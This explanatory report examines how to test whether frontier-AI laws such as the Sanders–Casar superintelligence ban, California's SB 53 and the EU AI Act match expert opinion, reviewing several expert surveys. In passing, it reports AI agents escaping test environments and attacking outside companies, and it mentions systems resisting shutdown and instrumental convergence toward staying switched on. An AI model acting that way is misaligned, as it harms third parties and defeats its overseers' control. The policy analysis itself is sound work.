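# Expert opinion on AGI and ASI policy: how to measure whether regulation reflects it

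## What it means for regulation to reflect expert opinion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people on most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that performs far better than the best human experts on most of them. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. People on every side of the debate over these rules claim that experts agree with them. Readers can check such a claim once they have worked out what it means.

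In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, said on the Senate floor that it was insane to keep building a technology that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control", as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Two weeks earlier California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had released recommendations for a stricter state law. CalMatters, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, attributed them to a panel of experts. The governor's own announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives the panel's four members a smaller role, stating that a state agency developed the report in consultation with them and the state's emergency office. In *Newsom: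 call a special session on AI safety*, the campaign group AI Special Session urges legislators to pass the report's recommendations and also to cap automated AI research at once. The campaigners quote the report's sentence "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately" and say they disagree with it.

These claims are hard to check. Sanders did not say who the knowledgeable people were or how many others disagree with them, and someone can believe that nobody can control a technology without supporting his bill. Newsom named his experts, but the views of four advisers he chose cannot show what the wider field thinks. If California's legislators did what the campaigners want, they could say they had acted on an expert-advised report while going further than it recommends.

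### The systems and the policies

Whether a regulation reflects expert opinion depends partly on how it defines the systems it covers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria from the bill, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models have done things close to some of these criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed during the summer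 of 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. So an expert who would ban a machine far cleverer than any human might not want to ban everything that fits the bill's definition. New York's law instead applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This threshold measures size, and only indirectly ability.

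The policy terms also need definitions. Transparency duties require a company to publish how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models, and to report serious incidents. Mandatory testing and audits go further by requiring someone to examine the models or the company's safety practices to a standard the company cannot waive. Under licensing, a company needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model. A pause stops some kinds of development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A prohibition outlaws a kind of system with no end date. In an international agreement, governments commit to common limits, or at least to sharing information about dangers.

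One bill can contain several policies. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. An expert might support one of these and reject the other two.

In early December 2026, the binding rules for frontier developers came from the European Union and a few American states. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI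 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but the Commission confirmed only the requests. In the United States, California's transparency law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Federal safeguards remain largely voluntary, including the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require audits, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms. Newsom's recommendations are not law either. Four legislators have drafted bills that draw on them, and he planned an executive order to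 prepare state agencies in case the bills pass, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

### Forecasts, risk judgements and policy judgements

Experts make three kinds of statement about AGI, which people often confuse in public argument. A forecast is about what will happen and when. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if more computing power keeps producing more capable models for another year or two, the result is likely to be what he calls "Powerful AI", comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre. A risk judgement is about how likely a bad outcome is. The Associated Press reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A policy judgement is about what governments should do.

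In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his forecast and his estimate of the risk alone might suggest that he wants a halt. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wants governments to slow development instead, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that design their own successors.

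Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, describes the stakes in similar terms, but he endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban. In a statement that Cappelletti quotes, he said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to Amodei's plan for a different reason. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026), they argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become. A survey about timelines and probabilities of disaster would miss this disagreement about what regulators can do.

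A little arithmetic helps here. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if a government does nothing new, *q* the probability if it adopts some measure, *H* the harm a catastrophe would do, and *C* the cost of the measure, including any benefits that people lose or wait longer for. An expert who weighs expected outcomes will favour the measure when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

A survey about risk usually measures only *p*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two experts expect AGI in the same year and both put *p* at 25 percent. The first thinks an American pause would lower the risk to 10 percent, because researchers would use the time to make models safer. The second thinks it would raise the risk to 30 percent, because less careful developers abroad would take the lead. By this reasoning, the first expert will support the pause if its drawbacks are small enough, while the second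 must oppose it unless it has some other benefit. A third expert might agree that a pause would lower the risk to 10 percent and still oppose it, because she places more value on the medical advances it would delay.

People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, backed the same bill as Cerón Uribe but made a much gloomier statement, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

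Sanders offers his sentence in support of a policy, but it reports a risk judgement. It may well be true and a good reason to worry, yet it doesn't show how many of those knowledgeable people want a permanent ban, or how many would want one on his definition of superintelligence. To find out whether a law reflects expert opinion, one has to compare it with experts' policy judgements.

### Congruence and influence

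Congruence is the match between what a law requires and what experts say it should require, whatever caused the match. Influence is the effect of expert advice on the content of a law. Either can occur without the other, so a law may match the experts' policy judgements even if the experts had nothing to do with it.

| | Expert advice changed the law | Expert advice did not change the law |
|---|---|---|
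| **The law matches expert opinion** | Legislators adopt a measure because experts recommended it | Legislators adopt the same measure for other reasons, such as pressure from companies or voters |
| **The law does not match expert opinion** | Legislators move towards the experts' advice but stop short of it | Legislators never receive the advice, or receive it and do something else |

California's SB 53 probably belongs in the lower left. After Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025. SB 53 takes a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by a group under Scott Singer, traces the first outline of that approach to the California report.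 But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California report also proposed evaluations by independent third parties, which SB 53 leaves optional. So the advice probably shaped the law, although the law falls short of it. The influence is only probable because a resemblance between a report and a later law is weak evidence that one caused the other.

A law can match expert opinion without having been influenced by it. CSIS found that the most heavily regulatory state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If most experts also favour what companies already do, such a law will match expert opinion even if the legislators listened only to the companies. Experts and legislators may also both react to the same hacking incident. Or experts may trim their proposals to what they think can pass, in which case politics has shaped expert opinion.

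The lower right also needs care, because a mismatch there can arise without neglect. The federal accord lets companies decide much of what Newsom's report would require. But Trump and the executives signed the accord in September, two months before the report appeared, so they cannot have ignored its recommendations.

A single law can belong in more than one cell. SB 53's rules on publishing safety practices may match what experts recommended in the report that preceded it, but the law requires less outside evaluation than they called for. It makes more sense to measure each provision separately than to judge the act as a whole.

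Whether congruence or influence matters more depends on the complaint. Someone who thinks the law is too weak to prevent a disaster cares mostly about what it requires, not where the idea came from. Influence matters more if the complaint is that the government listens only to companies, because a law that matches expert opinion by coincidence does not address that concern.

### The order of the work

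The measurement has seven steps. Their order matters mainly because an analyst who has already seen the law's score or the experts' answers can choose questions or people to get the result the analyst wants.

1. Fix the propositions. Each should state who must do what, to which systems, and under what conditions. "Experts support a cap on automated AI research" is too loose: the California report would give the state the power to impose one later and advises against imposing it now. "Experts support licensing" is no better, since the same report would have the state license the auditors, which is not the same as licensing AI models.

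2. Choose the experts. The analyst decides which kinds of knowledge count and writes the rule down before anyone answers. People who sign a statement in support of a bill have selected themselves, so their signatures show that some experts support it and cannot show what share do.

3. Ask them. Every expert gets the same propositions and can reject them, choose a weaker or stronger version, or say that they do not know. The questions should also find out each expert's preferred level, meaning how strict they want a measure to be, on the same scale that the analyst will use for the law.

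4. Test for agreement. Expert consensus here means agreement on a stated proposition, above a stated threshold, within a defined group of experts. If the threshold is two-thirds and 58 percent agree, there is a majority but no consensus, and the analyst should report it that way.

5. Score the law. Using written rules, the analyst turns each provision into a position on the scale from step 3. The comparison gives both the size of any gap and its direction, since a law can be stricter than experts want as well as weaker. A claim about congruence needs nothing beyond this point.

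6. Trace influence. This takes different evidence: drafts, amendments, testimony, dates, and some account of what legislators would have done without the advice.

7. Interpret the gap. Experts on AI may know a great deal about how a model could fail and much less about what a rule would cost, whether a court would uphold it, or how much risk the public is willing to bear. A legislature that departs from their advice may have weighed such things properly, or it may have given way to a lobby, and the size of the gap is the same in both cases.

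## What experts have said about AGI policy so far

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed several kinds of expert about advanced AI, including published AI researchers, specialists in AI safety and governance, national security officials and foreign policy analysts. Most of the safety and governance specialists want developers to test their models and let outsiders examine them. Experts disagree about how fast AI should advance. The surveys hardly cover licensing, pauses or prohibitions.

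The researchers also asked experts different questions. Some asked what companies should do, others whether a measure would work, and one group asked only what the experts thought would happen. The percentages below mean little without the questions the experts were asked.

### AI researchers on pace and safety research

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey from 5 to 24 October 2023, and the full results came out in a journal two years later. The researchers asked about a harder standard than AGI, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

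They asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39 percent) than slower (35 percent), and four in five wanted the current speed or close to it.

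The 35 percent figure does not measure support for a law. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about less careful developers abroad. No single country can legislate such a slowdown. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" might oppose an American law that slowed only American companies, or might want companies to slow down without any law.

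Grace and colleagues found much more agreement about research. Of the 1,329 people they asked, 70 percent said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49 percent in 2016 and 68 percent in 2022. But the researchers defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, so it includes work on biased hiring software as well as work on keeping control of an AGI. Adding an example about bias to the question for half of the respondents made no difference to the results.

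Survey respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. A majority called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

In the same survey, researchers' views on risk were a poor guide to their views on pace. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. About 65 percent wanted AI to progress at the current speed or faster. If the people who answered the pace question resembled the rest, more than a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Many researchers would therefore disagree with a politician who quoted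 the risk figure as evidence that they want to slow down. Of the 671 researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked, 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Opinions may well have moved since 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. AI Impacts ran a successor survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so even those answers predate the incidents that legislators were reacting to by the time it was published. University College London has asked a larger group, more than 4,000 researchers, about pace. A larger sample reduces random error, but researchers can state a preference about pace without saying who should change it or how.

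The most recent figure comes from an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a news site that covers computer security. Over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion in the field may have shifted since 2023, but comparing this result with that year's 35 percent is poor evidence of a shift, because the two surveys used different questions and different respondents. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a small majority in the sample may not be a majority in the field. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two groups who might oppose each other's preferred legislation.

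### What safety and governance specialists recommend

AI researchers know how the technology works, but most do not study how to make a company handle it safely. Two surveys went to people who study that question.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied. The survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents read 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do and rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered that they did not know.

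They agreed with nearly everything. For the average statement, 85.2 percent agreed and 4.6 percent disagreed. Seven practices reached 98 percent, which in a group of 51 means everyone but one person:

- assessing risks before deploying a model
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- having third parties audit models
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- placing safety restrictions on how people use a model
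- monitoring systems and their uses
- reviewing research internally before publishing it

The lower end of the list shows where these experts hesitated. Notifying other AGI companies was the only practice without majority support. Among those who answered, 13.2 percent disagreed with it, 28.9 percent neither agreed nor disagreed and 15.8 percent did not know, which leaves about 42 percent in favour. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement of any item, at 16.2 percent, or at most eight people. Companies scrutinising one another and notifying a government before deployment also had some of the lowest average scores (0.7 and 0.9). Practices that would slow a company down or give outsiders early warning of its plans were less popular than those a company could carry out by itself or with auditors it had hired.

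There are two reasons not to take the near-unanimity as a mandate for regulation. First, the statements concern what companies should do, and an expert can think that every company should publish its plans for keeping AI safe without wanting a law requiring it. Second, Schuett and colleagues meant their survey mainly to help identify best practices, which is several steps before legislation. They describe a process in which companies try out practices, the best ones become standards, and governments later write the standards into law.

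The other reason is that respondents could approve of all 50 practices without choosing between them or considering their costs. Schuett and colleagues based many of the statements on what AGI companies already did or planned to do. Employees of those companies agreed with the list more strongly (1.54 on average) than academics did (1.16). They may know better what is practical, or they may find it easier to endorse a list that describes their own workplace. A match between this survey and one of the state laws that mirror industry practice may therefore show only that both were based on that practice.

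Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking about law in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 took part. The answers date from between June 2024, when the researchers refined their list of measures at a workshop, and November 2024, when they published the results. Three of the researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

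Their survey covered 27 measures for developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risks because they were trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Experts rated how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful bias. The researchers told them to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it.

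Experts gave their highest ratings to reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91 percent thought would work, depending on the risk. The range was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before deployment, 62 to 87 percent for third-party audits before deployment, and 66 to 75 percent for whistleblower protection. When the experts had to pick the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

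One measure in the same study, which Uuk and colleagues call intolerable risk thresholds, is close to a conditional pause. A third party such as a regulator sets limits on risk or capability, and a company that crosses one must immediately halt development or deployment. The share of experts who thought this would reduce a given risk ranged from 51 to 78 percent, depending on the risk.

The experts qualified these numbers in their written comments. Several compared incident reporting to the system in aviation and wanted it to include near misses, while one warned that regulators could receive more reports than they could handle. Experts also worried that auditors might lack independence or expertise and that there are no standard evaluation methods. Some thought a risk assessment would be worth little if the company did it alone, since the company would have an interest in a favourable result.

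Uuk and colleagues asked experts how much each measure would lower the risk, which is *p* − *q* in the earlier inequality. They did not ask about its cost, *C*, so their results do not measure support. An expert could rate audits as highly effective and still oppose a law requiring them because of the expense. The researchers also told experts to assume good execution, which sets aside Westover and Sheffield's doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Experts who shared that doubt could have answered that a measure was not feasible, but for third-party audits only about 2 percent did.

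This difference in the questions probably explains much of the difference in the results. It is easier to agree that a company should have its models audited than to predict that audits will protect elections. Third-party audits got 98 percent agreement in the survey by Schuett and colleagues and 62 to 87 percent in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

### National security and foreign policy experts

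Few people in either group have worked in government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, therefore surveyed national security practitioners, with support from the Future of Life Institute. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87 percent of respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and that more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

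The survey covered "AGI-like" systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass humans in all of them. The median respondent expected the first AGI-like systems in 2032. A few respondents objected to the terms in their written comments, and one did not think they were useful for making policy.

On the trade-off between the speed of AI development and safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach. Another 20 percent leaned toward safety and 12 percent strongly prioritised it, while 27 percent leaned toward speed and 2 percent strongly prioritised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the group tilts slightly toward caution. It does, but the totals are 32 percent for safety and 29 percent for speed, a difference of three or four people. The gap is clearer among those with a strong preference, far more of whom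 chose safety than speed.

These preferences are mild for people with such grim views of the risk. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Fifty-six people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than the one they found acceptable, and 16 percent put it in the same range. In total, 61 percent judged the danger to be at or above their own limit, but only 32 percent of the wider group wanted to put safety ahead of speed. Those who answered both risk questions may differ from those who didn't, and some may believe that slowing American development would not reduce the danger. In either case, inferring demand for a slowdown from the risk figure would again overstate it.

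The practitioners also rated six approaches to preventing an AI catastrophe, from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). Testing and evaluating models came first, with 79 percent rating it 4 or 5 according to the report's summary and 74 percent according to its detailed findings. Technical safeguards came second, with 74 and 69 percent respectively. The figures may differ because one set leaves out people who were unsure. International coordination came last, with 44 percent.

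Yet 61 percent thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent opposed them. Seventeen percent were uncertain, and most of the rest gave conditional support, with doubts about whether anyone could design or enforce such an agreement. These results may not conflict, because a person can think an agreement is worth pursuing and still expect other measures to do more to prevent a catastrophe. The question was also about weapons, and an agreement to limit AGI training would be a separate treaty that different parties would have to accept.

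Agreement was strongest on limits to the use of AI in war. Ninety-six percent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. A smaller majority, 56 percent, supported a ban on weapons that kill without human authorisation. These limits apply to particular uses of AI and would not prevent a company from building an AGI.

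In a separate question closer to AGI itself, the researchers asked which of four combinations of autonomy and generality developers should prioritise. Only 10 percent chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, the combination most like an AGI. Choosing another option does not mean that the other 90 percent want governments to ban such systems.

Only one question in the IST survey was directly about the form of regulation, and only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered that part. Asked for the most effective regulatory approach to AI cyber risks, 36 percent chose federal minimum standards combined with sector-specific rules, 31 percent chose sector-specific rules alone, and 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add these up and report that 93 percent favour some regulatory standard, but a legislator has to pick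 one of the three approaches, and none had a majority. The question also didn't specify whether the rules would apply to the companies that develop AI or to the power stations and hospitals that need protecting from it.

The survey closed just before events that might have changed the answers. On 21 July, six days after the last response came in, OpenAI published its account of how its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face.

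On 30 July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey, funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, of 350 foreign policy experts. CFR announced that experts agree governance is failing. More than 80 percent of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

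CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, collected forecasts. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes the exercise as one of prediction, and none of the 14 questions in the questionnaire's "Policy Questions" section is about what a government should do. Respondents estimated, for instance, how likely it is that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with real verification, will be in force by 2035. Someone who thinks such a treaty is essential and someone who thinks it is a terrible idea could both answer "very unlikely". If CFR had also asked whether there should be a treaty, it would have had the policy judgements of 350 specialists on a subject where hardly any exist.

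One of the headline results also goes further than the questionnaire allows. CFR reports that more than 70 percent of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents were asked how much an accident, a war and other events would each shift their estimates if they happened in the next three years, so their answers can't show how likely they think an accident is.

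### Which measures have support, and from whom

The table below lists policy measures, with a column for each group whose answers are relevant to them. An empty cell means the researchers did not ask that group about the measure. The foreign policy experts have no column because CFR did not ask them to judge any measures.

The numbers in a row are not strictly comparable. In the column for Schuett and colleagues, a percentage is the share who agreed that companies should adopt a practice. For Uuk and colleagues, it is the share who agreed that a measure would work, given as a range across four risks. For the national security practitioners, it is the share who rated a measure's effectiveness 4 or 5 out of 5, unless the cell says otherwise.

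| Measure | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AGI safety and governance experts, 2023 (Schuett and colleagues) | Systemic-risk experts, 2024 (Uuk and colleagues) | National security practitioners, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher priority for safety research in society | 70% | | | |
| Risk assessment or testing of models | | 98% | 70–86% | 74% or 79% |
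| Third-party audits of models | | 98% | 62–87% | |
| Incident reports and shared security information | | No one opposed sharing security information | 70–91% | |
| Halt when a model crosses a limit set by a third party | | | 51–78% | |
| Notice to a government before deployment | | Majority, but among the lowest-scoring items | | |
| Slower progress | 35% prefer slower, 39% faster | | | 32% put safety first, 29% speed |
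| Arms control for AI-enabled weapons | | | | 61% support |
| Government licence to train or release a model | | | | |
| General pause on frontier development | | | | |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | | | | |

Support for testing is the most secure result in the table. Three groups with different training, surveyed over three years, all put it at or near the top. Both groups of specialists who were asked about outside scrutiny also rated it highly. Some of this agreement may not be independent, because Uuk and colleagues drew on the GovAI survey for many of their measures and both surveys recruited people who work on AI risk. That makes the practitioners' answers on testing more valuable as evidence, though many of them work on AI risk too.

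The AI researchers and the national security practitioners split in roughly the same way on how fast AI should advance, with about a third on each side and the rest in between. The two groups were asked quite different questions, so the similarity doesn't mean much. But neither result supports the claim that most experts want to slow down, or the claim that hardly any do. Cybernews's figure of over half is the main evidence that most do. It is also more recent than the other two results, which matters somewhat because AI agents broke into other companies' systems that year, and this may have changed experts' views.

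The bottom three rows are empty, although the Sanders–Casar bill contains all three measures. There are signed statements instead of survey results. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, people from across the political spectrum signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute published that statement and also supported two of the surveys in the table. This connection does not discredit the surveys, whose results offer little support for prohibition. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The number is striking, but it does not show what share of insiders agree.

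Even where the cells are filled, the surveys rarely describe anything a legislature has enacted. The experts who endorsed audits were considering an examination of a model before its release, so it is unclear whether they would find the yearly audits in Illinois's law adequate. New York's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Uuk and colleagues used the EU's threshold to specify which models they meant, but did not ask respondents whether it was set at the right level.

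Reporting duties have the same problem. The experts who favoured incident reports supported disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". They did not say how soon a company should report, what counts as an incident or how large the fine for failing to report should be. A law that gave companies two years to report would therefore match the survey as well as one that gave them two days.

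The proposals that divide legislators most are even further from what the surveys covered. Experts who said that a company should notify a government before deploying a model were not agreeing that the government should be able to block the deployment, which the Sanders–Casar bill would allow. None of the surveys in the table included a question about limiting automated AI research, the point on which AI Special Session differs from Newsom's report.

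## Choosing whose opinion counts

A survey of experts starts with a sampling frame, the list of people who could be invited. Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in one journal. Outsiders can check that rule, and it kept the researchers from picking people they knew. But it left out people who published only elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the chosen venues did not include the leading AI ethics conferences.

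Without such a rule, researchers tend to sample people they know. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool for comparing AI policies, which the researchers checked with experts from their own networks and people those experts recommended. Most of these people were based in the United States. Such a sample may be good enough for improving a tool, but it wouldn't support a claim about what experts want.

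### What each group can judge

The Sanders–Casar bill raises questions that require different kinds of expertise. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether the bill's definition of superintelligence picks out the dangerous systems, but has no special knowledge of what a pause would cost or whether a new federal department could run a licensing scheme. The table lists six groups that an analyst might survey about such a bill.

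| Group | What its members are qualified to judge | What might tilt their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | Whether a test measures what a law needs it to measure; whether computing power is a good proxy for ability | Their careers depend on AI research continuing; many have never worked on the largest models |
| Staff of frontier developers | What unreleased models can do; whether a company could meet a rule by its deadline | Salaries and shares; confidentiality; people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take these jobs |
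| Safety researchers | How a model might evade a test or a shutdown | Many chose the work because they already thought the danger was great; their grants depend on others thinking so |
| Lawyers and regulators | Whether an agency could enforce a duty and a court would uphold it | Lawyers have clients; an agency may want more powers, or fear duties it cannot staff |
| Security officials | Whether rival states would copy, steal or exploit; whether anyone could verify a treaty | A habit of seeing technology as a contest between states; evidence they cannot share |
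| Economists | What a rule would cost, and who would pay | Consulting work for companies; costs are easier to estimate than rare disasters |

The last column gives reasons to compare a group's answers with those of other groups, but not to discard that group's answers. A group's apparent self-interest does not always predict its views. In the GovAI survey, employees of AGI companies supported safety practices more strongly than academics did.

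Lawyers and regulators are hard to list because they have no equivalent of conference proceedings. Smith et al. (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, defined their groups by role instead. To count as a policymaker, someone needed experience of informing or advising on AI regulation or governance. The researchers found 56 such people through their own contacts and Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. This definition could cover both a person who drafted part of the EU's AI Act and a person who once advised a town council on AI.

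What security officials say is hard to check. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* reports that an anonymous national security expert urged dropping national security from the tool, partly because of the "we can't tell you how" nature of policy there. An official might oppose a treaty because of intelligence that no other respondent has seen, and the analyst could not tell this from a hunch.

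Some people belong to more than one group, such as a safety researcher who works at Anthropic. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), surveyed four overlapping groups of AI specialists. They sent only one questionnaire to a person on two lists, but counted the answer in both groups. This works if the analyst reports each group separately, but a combined total would count the same person twice.

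### How the answer changes with the group

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of expert how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38 percent among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest, but it comes from only 15 people.

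Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is closer to ASI as most people use the term. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

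| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |

All three groups agreed with the last statement on average. On the other two, academics and industry staff gave similar answers, while safety researchers strongly disagreed with both. But very few safety researchers answered, probably seven, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most had come through a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, which also funded the survey, so their scores may reflect that programme more than safety research in general.

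Field also asked people how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. It is the prediction that AI systems with quite different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew these ideas worried more. Fifteen percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

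Field suggests that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. That may be part of the explanation, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the view that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field then gave each respondent one of four short readings, chosen at random, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. People can't learn much about a subject in under five minutes of reading, but the experiment does not support the idea that information would persuade the sceptics.

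Requirements that seem like neutral tests of competence can change how worried a panel is. An analyst who counts only people who know the safety literature will get a more worried panel. Requiring a strong command of machine learning could make it less worried, because the safety researchers in this survey knew somewhat less about the field's harder concepts.

Company researchers and academics can disagree even when both groups know the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, which AI Special Session wants California to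 cap. Twenty of the 25 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most researchers at frontier developers saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

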